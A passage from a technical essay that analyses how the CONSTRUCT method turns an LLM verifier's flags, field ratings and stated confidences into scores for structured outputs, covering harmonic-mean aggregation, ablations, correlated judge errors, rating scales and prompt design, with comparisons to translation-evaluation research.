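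The extremes suggest that the software converts an average into a scale from 0.001 to 0.999. If the original scale ran from 0 to 1, the first name's average would have been 5/36, or 0.13888…. No combination of the answers described above gives that number, because four answers would have to add up to 0.5555…, and each of them is a whole number of hundredths. But suppose the software stretches the range from 0.05 to 0.95 instead:

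published score = 0.001 + 0.998 × (average − 0.05) ÷ 0.9

Then the average was exactly 0.175, so the four answers add up to 0.7. Two flags (0.1 each) and two ratings of 0.25 would give that total. So the paper's rules, followed by a simple stretch, reproduce the odd decimal exactly.

This is an inference from one number, which could have been produced in other ways. According to Cleanlab's *Config*, the number of checking prompts is a setting, and the software runs them in a fixed order until it reaches that number, so a given run may not include all five. The package can also generate extra answers and compare them. For structured outputs, Cleanlab's *Types* lists a comparison by Jaccard similarity, the share of elements that two answers have in common, which can easily produce ninths. The package is open source, so developers can look up the formula.

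Stretching the scores would not change their ranking, and a score of 0.5 would stay at 0.5, but it would affect thresholds near the ends of the range. For example, a cut-off of 0.96 would reject every field under the published rules but not in the tutorial. Cleanlab's *Advanced Usage*, a guide to the separate program, advises choosing a quality setting before setting thresholds, because the range of scores can differ slightly between settings.

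### What a flag cannot express

The verifier flags only top-level fields, and many schemas have few of those. The sample insurance claim contains 20 values grouped into four top-level fields: a header, the policy details, the insured objects and the incident description. One wrong date in the header lowers the score for everything else in it, including the claim number and the customer's name. In the appendix's data-table example, the field for column maxima holds two values. The verifier noted that one was correct and the other wrong, and the whole field scored 0.05.

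This is consistent with how Goh and Mueller define a correct field, since a block with one error is wrong. It is less useful to the reviewer, who has to find the error inside the block using only the written reason. Lists have the same problem. A Company field with five names is one field, and a missing sixth name makes it wrong. A developer could flatten the schema so that each value becomes its own field, but each of the two rating calls would then have to produce 20 ratings for the claim. Ratings may become less reliable as one call has to produce more of them.

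Another weakness is that an unflagged field scores 0.9 whether the verifier checked it and found nothing wrong or never looked at it. The two rating calls don't have this problem, because the verifier must write an entry for each field. An empty list is especially hard to interpret because it is both the right answer for a perfect output and the easiest answer for a verifier that hasn't checked the fields. The confidence assessment reduces the risk by telling the verifier to go through every field, but the required format doesn't show whether it did.

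The rule also requires the software to match each name in the verifier's list to a field in the schema. If the verifier writes "invoice date" where the schema has "invoice_date", an exact comparison fails. With nested schemas, the verifier might name the specific subfield that is wrong, such as "header.report_date", which is not a top-level field. Goh and Mueller don't say how CONSTRUCT handles such cases. If the software ignores names it doesn't recognize, the field counts as unflagged, and its final score is 0.2 too high.

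A simple way to prevent unmatched field names is to use constrained decoding with a schema that restricts the verifier's "field_name" entry to the actual field names. A developer who can't do this should at least record unmatched names and treat them as a reason to review the document.

Finally, the list and the overall number can contradict each other. Under the prompts, the verifier should give a very low number if it flags anything, but no rule enforces this. It might flag the date and still give 85, or flag nothing and give 20. In both cases, the field-level scores come from the list. The second case is more worrying for a reviewer because the low number apparently reflects uncertainty that the verifier has not assigned to any field.

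### Weighted errors in translation

Translation researchers have been turning marked errors into numbers for much longer, and they weight them by severity. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a professional marks each error in a translation and assigns it a category, such as omission or grammar, and a severity. The weights that Freitag, Foster and colleagues proposed in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) became common in machine translation research. A major error subtracts 5 points, a minor one 1 point, and a minor punctuation error 0.1. A passage too garbled for anyone to pick out individual errors subtracts 25. A sentence with one major and three minor errors therefore loses 8 points.

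They fixed the weight for minor errors at 1, tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors, and chose 5 because it gave a stable ranking of translation systems while still distinguishing between the systems. Goh and Mueller report no comparable search for α and β.

Language models can also mark the errors. *GEMBA-MQM* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023) gave GPT-4 a source text, its translation and the same three worked examples for every language pair. GPT-4 listed the errors with their severities, and fixed weights turned the list into a score. As in CONSTRUCT, the model makes categorical judgements and a rule supplies the numbers. The method was among the best at ranking translation systems, though Kocmi and Federmann advised caution because it relied on a proprietary model. *The Devil Is in the Errors* (Fernandes and colleagues, 2023) found that a similar method of listing errors gave better results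 than simply asking the model for a score, particularly with larger models.

Severity weights don't carry over directly to structured outputs. A translation with a minor error is still mostly good, but a total that is fifty cents off is wrong. If a developer added grades to CONSTRUCT's flags, the grades should express how likely a field is to be wrong, not how bad the error would be. A value that contradicts the document might then score 0.05, and one that the verifier can't confirm might score 0.4. Severity could still help decide which flagged field to check first.

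More recently, human evaluation of translation has moved closer to the flag-first format. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) introduced *Error Span Annotation*, in which people mark errors as major or minor and then give the translation an overall score from 0 to 100. They choose the score themselves instead of calculating it from the errors. Marking errors mainly prepares them to make that choice, much as CONSTRUCT's list of flags prepares the verifier. In a comparison on English–German translations, the method was faster and cheaper than MQM at the same quality, and the organizers of the main annual machine translation competition adopted it that year.

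## How are several verifier answers combined into one score?

CONSTRUCT also scores the whole document by taking the plain average of five numbers, one from each call. For the document-level prompt and the two flag-first prompts, the number is the overall confidence that the verifier outputs. The two calls that rate every field produce no overall confidence, so the software uses the harmonic mean of each call's ratings.

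Suppose the generator had got the invoice date right, so that only the total was wrong. With invented answers, the calculation might look like this:

| Call | Verifier's answer | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Document-level prompt | 30 out of 100 | 0.30 |
| Numeric field ratings | 100, 100, 20, 95 | 0.50 |
| Phrase field ratings | Certain, Certain, Uncertain, Mostly Certain | 0.55 |
| Accuracy assessment | flags the total, then states 5 out of 100 | 0.05 |
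| Confidence assessment | flags nothing, then states 9 out of 10 | 0.90 |

The average is 0.46. Scoring takes five calls no matter how long the schema is. A separate call for each field would require 56 calls for the personal-data set, and one company told Goh and Mueller that it hit its provider's usage limits when it tried this with more than 50 fields.

The accuracy assessment contributes only the 5 that the verifier stated after flagging the total. The calculation does not use the flags themselves, and α and β affect only field-level scores. If the verifier had flagged the total and then stated 90, the document score would have been 0.63.

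An example in Goh and Mueller's appendix suggests that such contradictions occur. Two of the eight fields in the data-table output score 0.05, which is possible only if both flag-first calls flagged them and both rating calls gave them 0. Both harmonic means should therefore be close to zero, yet the document scored 0.418. If the paper's formulas hold even roughly, the three stated confidences must have averaged about 0.7. Even if the document-level prompt produced 100, the two flag-first calls must still have averaged about 0.5 after flagging two fields, although both prompts include an instruction to give a very low number in that case.

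If a call times out, CONSTRUCT averages the rest. In the invoice example, losing the accuracy assessment would raise the score from 0.46 to 0.56, and losing the confidence assessment would lower it to 0.35. Timeouts may not be random, because a verifier that finds many errors has more to write, so the call that finds the most errors could be the one that times out. Goh and Mueller don't report how often calls are dropped.

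The explanation for a low document score comes from the call that returned the lowest number, here the accuracy assessment. The reviewer reads why the total is wrong but is not told that another call found nothing to flag.

### Is the harmonic mean a soft minimum?

The harmonic mean of *n* scores is *n* divided by the sum of their reciprocals:

harmonic mean = n ÷ (1/S₁ + 1/S₂ + … + 1/Sₙ)

For the numeric ratings above, the harmonic mean is 4 ÷ (1/1 + 1/1 + 1/0.20 + 1/0.95), or 0.50, while the arithmetic mean is 0.79. Low scores have large reciprocals, so they lower the harmonic mean more than the arithmetic mean. Goh and Mueller chose the harmonic mean because one wrong field makes the whole output wrong. They describe it as a soft minimum, meaning that it should stay near the lowest score.

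How near it stays depends on the number of fields:

| Field scores | Minimum | Product | Harmonic mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 fields: one at 0.05, the rest at 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| 56 fields: one at 0.05, the rest at 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 7 fields, all at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 56 fields, all at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With 7 fields, one bad score pulls the harmonic mean down to 0.27, which is a clear warning. With 56 fields, the same score gives a harmonic mean of 0.75, far above the lowest score. If all the other fields score 1, a single field has to score below 1/(*n* + 1) to bring the harmonic mean under 0.5. That threshold is 0.125 for 7 fields and about 0.018 for 56.

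This makes the harmonic mean very sensitive to small differences at the bottom of the rating scale when the schema is long. If the verifier rates one of 56 fields 2 out of 100 and the others 100, the harmonic mean is 0.53. A rating of 1 gives 0.36, and a rating of 0 gives 0. The drop is even steeper on the phrase scale, because its lowest score above 0 is 0.25. One "Uncertain" among 56 fields leaves the harmonic mean at 0.95, while one "Likely Incorrect" reduces it to 0.

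Within one dataset, every document has the same number of fields, so the dilution harms the ranking less. A document with one field at 0.05 still ranks below a document with perfect ratings, and a second such field lowers the harmonic mean from 0.75 to 0.60. Dilution is a bigger problem when a company sends documents with different schemas to the same review queue. A threshold of 0.5 on the harmonic mean would catch the short document in the table but miss the long one. Averaging in the three stated confidences reduces this problem if the verifier detected the error in those calls.

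Goh and Mueller support the harmonic mean by citing a statistical method for combining p-values from dependent tests. A p-value is the probability of seeing a result at least as extreme by chance. Diluting a single low p-value makes sense because among 56 tests, one will often look striking by chance. The same reasoning partly applies to fields. If a verifier wrongly gives a very low rating to 2% of correct fields, independently, it will do so at least once in 68% of fully correct documents with 56 fields. A lone low rating is therefore weaker evidence of an error in a long document than in a short one. How much weaker depends on the verifier's rate of false alarms, but the harmonic mean dilutes the rating by the same amount whatever that rate is.

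### What each rule implies about errors

If each field score were the true probability that the field is correct, the arithmetic mean of the scores would be the expected share of correct fields, even if errors in different fields were related. This is useful, but it is not the probability that the whole document is correct.

If errors were independent, the product would be the probability that every field is correct. The minimum would be the upper limit on that probability, since a document can't be more likely to be correct than its most doubtful field. The probability reaches that limit only if the most doubtful field is wrong whenever any other field is. For 56 fields at 0.95, all the errors would have to fall in the same 5% of documents, with all 56 fields wrong in each.

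The harmonic mean is never lower than the minimum, so it can't underestimate the probability that the document is correct, and it often overestimates it. If one field has a 0.05 probability of being correct and the other 55 are certain, the document's probability is 0.05 however errors are related, but the harmonic mean is 0.75. No general assumption about how errors occur together leads to this formula, so it is better understood as a way to rank documents.

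Real errors are closer to independent than to perfectly clustered. On the personal-data set, GPT-5 had an average field accuracy of 97.9% and got 46% of documents entirely correct. If every field is scored at 97.9%, the product gives 30%, the share of entirely correct documents expected if errors were independent. The minimum and the harmonic mean both give 97.9%.

The product would therefore be the natural choice if the verifier's ratings were accurate probabilities. But it is very sensitive to the rating the verifier gives fields it approves. If the verifier rates every correct field 99 out of 100, a correct 56-field document scores 0.57. If it rates them 95, the document scores 0.06, barely above the 0.05 for a document with one obvious error rated 5 and 55 fields rated 100. The harmonic mean separates those last two documents clearly, giving the correct one 0.95 and the one with the error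 0.75.

The minimum separates them even better, with scores of 0.95 and 0.05. But a single false alarm determines the score, and a document with five bad fields scores no worse than a document with one. Goh and Mueller report no results for the minimum or the product, so we can't tell from their experiments whether the harmonic mean was the best choice.

A single score of 0 makes the combined score 0 under three of the four rules, the minimum, the product and the harmonic mean. The harmonic mean formula would divide by zero, but its value approaches 0 as any score does, so 0 is the sensible result. The arithmetic mean barely changes, falling to 0.98 if one of 56 fields scores 0 and the rest score 1. Zeros are likely to be common, since both rating scales go down to 0. A mistaken 0 does limited damage in CONSTRUCT, since each call makes up only a fifth of the document score.

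The paper does not explain how the software handles zeros. In three of the four appendix examples, at least one field got a 0 from both rating calls, so both harmonic means should be 0. If the stated confidences were whole numbers, the document scores would then be multiples of 0.002. The printed scores are 0.103577, 0.411233 and 0.418131, so the software must do something more. It may replace each 0 with a small positive number. If one of 56 ratings is 0 and the rest are perfect, replacing the 0 with 0.001, the lowest field score in Cleanlab's tutorial, gives a harmonic mean of 0.05, while replacing it with 0.01 gives 0.36.

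### Removing one call at a time

To see whether all five calls were necessary, Goh and Mueller removed each in turn and measured how much AUROC fell across their benchmarks, in relative terms:

| Call removed | Fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Document-level prompt | 4.4% |
| Numeric field ratings | 3.2% |
| Phrase field ratings | 3.6% |
| Accuracy assessment | 3.8% |
| Confidence assessment | 5.7% |

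If the full method had an AUROC of 0.90, removing the confidence assessment would lower it to about 0.85, and removing the numeric ratings would lower it to about 0.87. None of the many types of extra calls tried improved AUROC by as much as 1%.

The field-level scores don't use the document-level prompt, so removing it could have hurt only the document scores. Goh and Mueller don't specify whether their aggregate covers both kinds of score. If it does, the document scores fell by more than 4.4%. They also give no margins of error, and one of the four datasets may contain as few as 30 documents, so the five calls may rank differently on other data.

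The reported losses from dropping one of the five calls are more than three times the reported gains from adding a sixth, which is a surprisingly large difference. If calls were interchangeable, a fifth would reduce the noise in the average only about one and a half times as much as a sixth (1/4 − 1/5 compared with 1/5 − 1/6). Perhaps each of the five calls catches something particular and the extra ones mostly repeated them. Goh and Mueller also tried many designs before settling on these five, so they may have picked a set that happens to work well together on this kind of data.

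Each flag-first call produces flags and then a stated confidence. The test removed both at once, so it can't show which one accounted for the loss. An experimenter could separate the two by keeping the call but leaving its flag values out of the field-level average, and then by asking for the stated confidence without a list of flags. The choice of α and β and the use of the harmonic mean are also untested. The most informative missing comparison would be one prompt repeated five times, which would help show how much of the benefit comes from having different prompts and how much from having five answers.

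### When does averaging help?

Goh and Mueller argue for several verifier calls because a single call can make unpredictable mistakes. They compare this to asking a few colleagues, and vary the task, the scale and the reasoning instructions so that the calls make different mistakes.

How much this helps depends on how far the calls share their errors. Suppose *k* answers are equally noisy and the errors of any two have correlation *r*. The average then keeps this share of the noise variance:

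share that remains = r + (1 − r) ÷ k

Averaging five verifier calls leaves 20% of a single call's error variance if the errors are unrelated, 60% if their correlation is 0.5, and all of it if the calls always make the same errors. Extra calls reduce only the part of the error that the calls don't share. If every prompt leads the verifier to misread the same field, the average will be just as wrong as each answer.

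Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap for nine models from seven model families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

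effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. Five judges are already equivalent to 1.96, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the figure above 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two related datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although finding the best model requires an answer key.

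These were votes on categories, so the figures don't transfer directly to averaged field ratings. Still, all nine judges were wrong 9.1% of the time when they agreed, which suggests caution about relying on agreement. CONSTRUCT's five calls go to a single model, which could make their errors overlap even more, although the varied prompts work against this. Goh and Mueller don't report how correlated the errors are, but a developer with labelled examples can calculate it in a few lines of code.

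Repeating one prompt and averaging the scores helps a little. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare successful and failed attempts at computer tasks. The verifier preferred the successful attempt 74.7% of the time with one evaluation and 77.5% with the average of sixteen. They explain that averaging reduces random variation but not consistent bias. It worked slightly better to split the question into three criteria: whether the attempt met the requirements, whether the output had the expected form, and whether the logs showed errors. Each criterion alone reached between 75.2% and 76.4%, and the three together reached 78.3%.

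Their results also suggest that combining evaluations reduces ties, a benefit largely separate from cancelling errors. A conventional judge that gave whole-number scores tied on 26.7% of the comparisons with one evaluation and on 5.5% with sixteen. CONSTRUCT's individual calls are also coarse, since a flag has two values and the phrase scale has five. Averaging them produces many more distinct scores, so some of the AUROC lost in the ablation may come from additional ties.

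*When to Rethink* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, makes the comparison missing from Goh and Mueller's work. It started with five copies of one checking prompt for the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B, then replaced the copies one by one with different prompts. Accuracy generally rose with each replacement and was best overall with five different prompts, though the gains levelled off. The number of checks stayed the same, so the improvement came from the variety of prompts.

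In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent search for prompts that would help the open model GPT-OSS-120B find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. Twelve prompts together led it to all but three of the errors, while the strictest prompt alone caught 108. One prompt asked the model to repair the proof and to reject it if it needed real repairs. This took advantage of the model's tendency to fill gaps in a proof without identifying them as errors.

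Counting an error whenever any prompt reports one can reject many correct proofs, since some of these prompts rejected up to 37.3% of them. To verify proofs, Naik and colleagues therefore used a vote of twelve calls, with one general prompt run five times and seven specialised prompts run once each. They accepted a proof if at least eight calls approved it. Compared with the best of three ordinary grading prompts, the vote improved balanced accuracy (the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected) by up to 9.1%. Part of this gain may come from using twelve calls instead of one. In CONSTRUCT's average, as in this vote, a single objection counts but doesn't decide the result. If one call gives 0 and the other four give 1, the document scores 0.8.

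Using different models seems to help more than using different prompts. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), adding scores from the same judge with a changed prompt or sampling randomness improved results by only 1.1% on average. Adding other models helped more. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared groups of three judges that differed in model, rating scale or level of detail in the prompt. Changing only the model reduced bias by 27.9% and 18.6% in its two comparisons, more than changing only the scale or only the prompt. Varying the prompt and scale along with the model reduced bias further.

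CONSTRUCT varies the prompts and scales but uses one verifier model for all five calls. Sending one or two of those calls to another provider's model would be worth testing, and would cost about the same if prices are similar. The gain may be small, because in Kohli's results the three pairs of models with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies. A much weaker second model could also make the score less accurate, since a plain average weights every call equally.

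## How does the way of asking change the scores?

CONSTRUCT's five calls differ in several ways at once, including the scale, the strictness of the wording and whether the verifier must comment on every field. The ablation therefore can't separate the effects of these differences. Other researchers have changed such choices one at a time, but mostly on tasks other than checking structured outputs.

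### How many points should the scale have?

Prompts usually ask for a confidence score from 0 to 100. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested whether another range works better. Six models answered 3,136 questions on general knowledge, school maths and common misconceptions, and gave a whole-number confidence score after each answer. Accuracy varied by less than one percentage point across scales from 0–5 to 0–100, so any change in the confidence scores came from the scale, not from better or worse answers.

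On the 0–100 scale, no model used more than 28 of the 101 values, and each model's three most common values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68.4% of the questions and got 79% of those right.

Dai and Wang compared the scales with meta-d′, a measure from psychology of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It uses a cut-off for high confidence, such as 0.9 after rescaling to between 0 and 1. Suppose a model is highly confident in 84% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Each share is converted to a z-score, the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area below it. The z-scores are about 1 and 0, and meta-d′ is the difference, about 1. A more cautious model with high confidence in 50% of its right answers and 16% of its wrong ones also gets about 0 − (−1) = 1, because meta-d′ measures separation rather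 than overall confidence.

Dividing meta-d′ by d′, which normally measures how well someone does the task itself, gives the efficiency. The table shows it for the six models and for Llama-3-8B, which Dai and Wang added for this comparison:

| Model | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
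| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The 0–20 scale was best for every model and the 0–5 scale was worst. The gain over 0–100 was between 0.03 and 0.08. The 0–20 scale also had the lowest ECE, which fell from 0.08 to 0.05 for GPT-5.2.

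The likely reason for the gain is that the 0–20 scale partly breaks models' tendency to write certain round numbers. For Llama 4 Maverick, multiples of five received 92.4% of the leading candidates' probability on the 0–100 scale, compared with 67.3% on 0–20. A finer scale can't explain the gain, because between 88.7% and 96.5% of the answers on 0–100 were multiples of five, and there are 21 of those, as many as there are points on the 0–20 scale.

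Raising the bottom of the scale, "no confidence at all", from 0 to 60 lowered every model's efficiency. GPT-5.2's fell from 0.92 to 0.69. The models kept giving scores near the top instead of spreading them over the new range.

Some of these differences may come from the measure. An answer of 95 becomes 0.95 on a 0–100 scale but 0.875 on a 60–100 scale, which falls below the 0.9 cut-off. Only a 10 scores above 0.9 on a 0–10 scale, while both 19 and 20 do on a 0–20 scale. Dai and Wang also compute d′ from the confidence scores, which makes the efficiency harder to interpret than in psychology. They give AUROC only for the 0–100 scale, so we don't know how much the ranking of right and wrong answers improved.

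The models in this study rated their own answers to questions, without first arguing for or against them. A verifier is given the source document and, in CONSTRUCT, writes a critique before it gives a number. We can therefore only infer that a 0–20 scale would also suit verifiers, but a developer with labelled outputs can test it by changing one number in the prompt and dividing the ratings by 20. In CONSTRUCT, the change would also affect the harmonic mean, because the lowest rating above zero would be 0.05 instead of 0.01. If one field got that rating and the other 55 got 1, the harmonic mean would be 0.75 instead of 0.36.

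### Scales for judges

Research on models that grade other models' answers gives a different ranking of rating scales. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six models rate the same 150 items on three scales. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls if one rater is always more generous. The intraclass correlation between the average student and the average model was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10.

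The 0–5 scale did best in Li and colleagues' study and worst in Dai and Wang's, but the two results are compatible. Li and colleagues allowed fractions such as 3.5, so their 0–5 scale was no coarser than the others. They also measured agreement with people, who used the same three scales, so some of the difference may come from the people's scores. Neither study supports using a 0–5 scale of whole numbers to find errors.

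The choice of scale mattered less for well-defined tasks. When the same model rated the same items on all three scales, its rescaled scores agreed more closely for sentence similarity (about 0.94 on average) than for the quality of chatbot answers (0.74). Checking a date against an invoice is more like rating sentence similarity, so the scale may matter less for a verifier than for a judge of quality.

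If the provider exposes token probabilities, a developer can get a finer score without asking the verifier for a more precise number. Kwok and colleagues had their verifier rate attempts at computer tasks on a 20-point scale, then averaged the possible grades, weighting each by its probability. If the probability is split between 14 and 15, the score falls between them. Averaging twenty grades instead of using only one raised the share of comparisons in which the verifier ranked the successful attempt higher from 73.1% to 77.5%.

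A flag is the other extreme, a scale with only two points. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared true/false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. Two judge models used both formats to assess whether answers to medical and science questions met a list of criteria. The reference labels were the majority votes of three stronger models. GPT-OSS-20B's ratings matched these labels less often than its true/false verdicts in all four settings, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B's ratings matched them more often than its verdicts in three of the four.

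Ratings also reduced ties between answers in all eight settings, and in seven they were more stable when the judge answered the same question again. A rating separates items that a flag would leave tied, though it isn't reliably more accurate. This is a reason to collect both, as CONSTRUCT does, although its ratings and flags come from different prompts.

### Words or numbers

CONSTRUCT's verifier also rates fields in words, from "Certain" to "Likely Incorrect". Words might avoid a model's tendency to write 95 or 100, but a rule is needed to turn them into numbers.

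*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) compares confidence expressed in words with confidence given as a number, using factual questions. In one condition, the model answered in ordinary sentences and was told to hedge when uncertain, with phrases such as "I believe" or "possibly". A small model trained on people's ratings of such sentences then turned each answer into a score. In the other condition, the model wrote a number itself. Refusals to answer counted as zero confidence for AUROC and were excluded from the calibration figures.

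On the hardest set of questions, words gave the higher AUROC for five of ten models and numbers for the other five. The averages were nearly equal, at 0.675 for words and 0.667 for numbers, but individual models differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.818 with words and only 0.492 with numbers, while GPT-5 reached 0.528 with words and 0.723 with numbers. Words were better calibrated for seven of the ten models. On two easier sets, where three of the models can be compared, numbers gave the higher AUROC in five of six cases.

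Without the instruction to hedge, most models sounded equally sure of right and wrong answers, and Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC fell to 0.616. A verifier that only comments on each field may therefore express little of its uncertainty unless the prompt includes that instruction.

These free sentences can express more than CONSTRUCT's five fixed phrases, which form a five-point scale with words as labels. Dai and Wang's results suggest that five or six points are too few, at least with digits. But software can convert the fixed phrases into numbers without a trained model. Their meaning is still uncertain. Tao and colleagues note that readers could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% or 70%. A developer with labelled examples can count how often fields the verifier called "Uncertain" were correct instead of guessing.

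No published test compares ratings in words with numeric ratings for the fields of a structured output. CONSTRUCT's ablation comes closest. Removing the phrase ratings worsened the results by about the same amount as removing the numeric ratings, but the two prompts also differ in strictness and in what the verifier has to explain.

### Explaining before or after the score

In all five of CONSTRUCT's calls, the verifier writes an explanation before its score, so that the explanation can make the score more accurate. But an explanation can also mislead the verifier, and experiments have given conflicting results about which effect is stronger.

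Zhang and colleagues compared three formats: critique then verdict, verdict then critique, and verdict alone. Putting the verdict first gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. They suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then give a verdict that matches it. In seven of the eight settings, critiques also supported the verdict more consistently when they came after it. This is unsurprising, since the model can write the critique to fit a verdict it has already given.

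Judges that gave the verdict before the critique also recognised more of the answers that met a criterion but fewer of those that failed it. That is a poor trade-off for a verifier whose main job is to catch mistakes. Writing the critique first seems to make a judge stricter, even without an instruction to argue against the answer, such as the one in CONSTRUCT's document-level prompt.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about weak judges. It measured whether a judge's decisions were consistent, for example whether the answer with the higher score also won a direct comparison. Removing the explanation made most judges less consistent. On hard comparisons, Qwen3-30B got 52% worse, while DeepSeek-V3 was stable or improved slightly.

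The two studies' results may differ because one measured accuracy and the other measured consistency. Their weak judges also differed in size, with 3 billion parameters in one and 30 billion in the other. Neither study tested GPT-4.1-mini, the verifier Goh and Mueller used, and neither checked fields against a document. Asking for an explanation before the score is still a reasonable default for a verifier that doesn't reason before it answers, mainly because this order seems to catch more failures. The order should matter less for a reasoning model, which has already worked through the problem before it writes its visible answer.

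A generator can also state its confidence before it produces anything. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, trained models to predict how often they would get a question right, using their success rate over several attempts as the target. For a 3-billion-parameter model, ECE on maths problems fell from 0.54 to 0.09, and stating the confidence took only about ten tokens. Because the score describes the task rather than a particular output, two different extractions from the same invoice should get the same score, so it can't show which one has the wrong total. The score could still help a company decide which documents to send to a stronger generator.

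### Marking errors before rating the whole

With a flag-first prompt, the model explains its score by listing errors first. The closest human precedent is error span annotation, in which raters mark the errors in a translation before they score it. Marking makes raters look at specific words and gives them a record to consult when they choose the score. Unlike a rater, who can erase a mark, the model can't remove a field it has already listed.

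The translation results don't show whether flagging errors improves the score a verifier gives. In error span annotation, people gave the scores. In the experiments where language models marked the errors, fixed weights converted those errors into a score, so the experiments tested the model's error list, not a score the model gave after writing it.

Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026), in *VERDI*, provide the nearest test outside translation. They work for the job site Indeed, where they check machine-written text about jobs and candidates against source documents. Their usual prompt asked one overall question, such as whether an attribution was accurate. The alternative had the verifier extract the individual claims, check each against the source and then give its verdict, all in one call. The verifier was GPT-4.1-mini, the same model that Goh and Mueller used, and people had labelled about 476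 examples for each kind of check:

| What the verifier checked | Accuracy with one overall question | Accuracy claim by claim |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution present | 96.2% | 98.7% |
| Attribution accurate | 80.5% | 88.1% |
| Skills relevant | 79.2% | 89.2% |
| No overpromising | 95.8% | 96.0% |
| Job details accurate | 95.6% | 82.1% |
| Logically plausible | 100% | 91.4% |

With the claim-by-claim prompt, accuracy rose on four checks and fell on two. Qi and colleagues attribute the falls to outdated labels, because the prompt applied stricter criteria than the people who labelled the examples. A later review confirmed 67 such cases. But the two falls add up to roughly 105 additional disagreements with the labels, so the stricter prompt may also have rejected some text that was fine.

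They also tested whether software could compute a better confidence from the verifier's written checks than the number the verifier gave itself. The software used features such as the share of reasoning steps that agreed with the verdict, with weights fitted to labelled examples. The computed confidence had a higher AUROC than the verifier's number for the accuracy of attributions (0.825 against 0.632) and the relevance of skills (0.877 against 0.610), but a lower one for the presence of attributions (0.806 against 0.851) and overpromising (0.459 against 0.735).

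A verifier's intermediate judgements can thus contain information that its final number loses, at least when it compares facts with a source. This supports using flags directly for field-level scores. A developer could also send a document to a reviewer when the verifier contradicts itself in a flag-first call, for example by flagging two fields and then stating a high confidence. In Qi and colleagues' data, disagreement between a verifier's steps and its conclusion was a sign of an unreliable verdict.

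Goh and Mueller give no figures for how much flagging fields first improves the document-level number.

### One call for all fields or one for each

Goh and Mueller compared two ways of getting field-level scores from their baseline judge. The judge either rated every field in a single call or rated each field in a separate call, with an instruction to ignore the rest. It was consistently better at detecting wrong fields with separate calls, as measured by both AUROC and precision among the lowest-scored fields.

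They attribute this to the verifier's limited capacity, described earlier. Rating fields in sequence may add to the problem. In a single call, each rating follows all the earlier ones, so a verifier that has just rated thirty fields 10 out of 10 may continue the pattern. When a verifier rates only one field per call, it has no earlier ratings to follow and can use its whole explanation for that field.

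The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the single call returned JSON while the separate calls returned ordinary text with the rating in brackets, and the format may have affected the ratings. Both versions used the generic wording about helpfulness, creativity and detail. A prompt about correctness alone might narrow the gap, because the verifier would have fewer criteria to apply to each field.

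Separate calls use more input tokens because each one repeats the request, schema and output. If these total 3,000 tokens, a single call uses 3,000, CONSTRUCT's five calls use about 15,000, and separate calls for 56 fields use 168,000. Running the calls in parallel saves time, but the tokens still count towards the provider's per-minute limit, which caused problems for the company with more than 50 fields per document.

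CONSTRUCT outperformed the separate calls using only five calls, but it also had better prompts. The result therefore doesn't show that five varied calls beat one call per field when both use suitable wording. Goh and Mueller didn't test separate calls with CONSTRUCT's instructions. For a schema with four fields, such calls would cost slightly less than CONSTRUCT.

A developer could also split 56 fields into seven groups of eight, keeping related fields such as the street and postcode together. Or the verifier could rate all the fields in one call and then check only the most important ones, such as the total and the bank account, in separate calls. Goh and Mueller don't report results for either approach, so we don't know how quickly ratings get worse as a call includes more fields.

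### Strict wording and the threshold for flagging

All of CONSTRUCT's prompts attribute the output to an untrustworthy assistant, and the accuracy assessment tells the verifier to be extremely strict. This wording will probably produce more flags, but they won't necessarily be more accurate.

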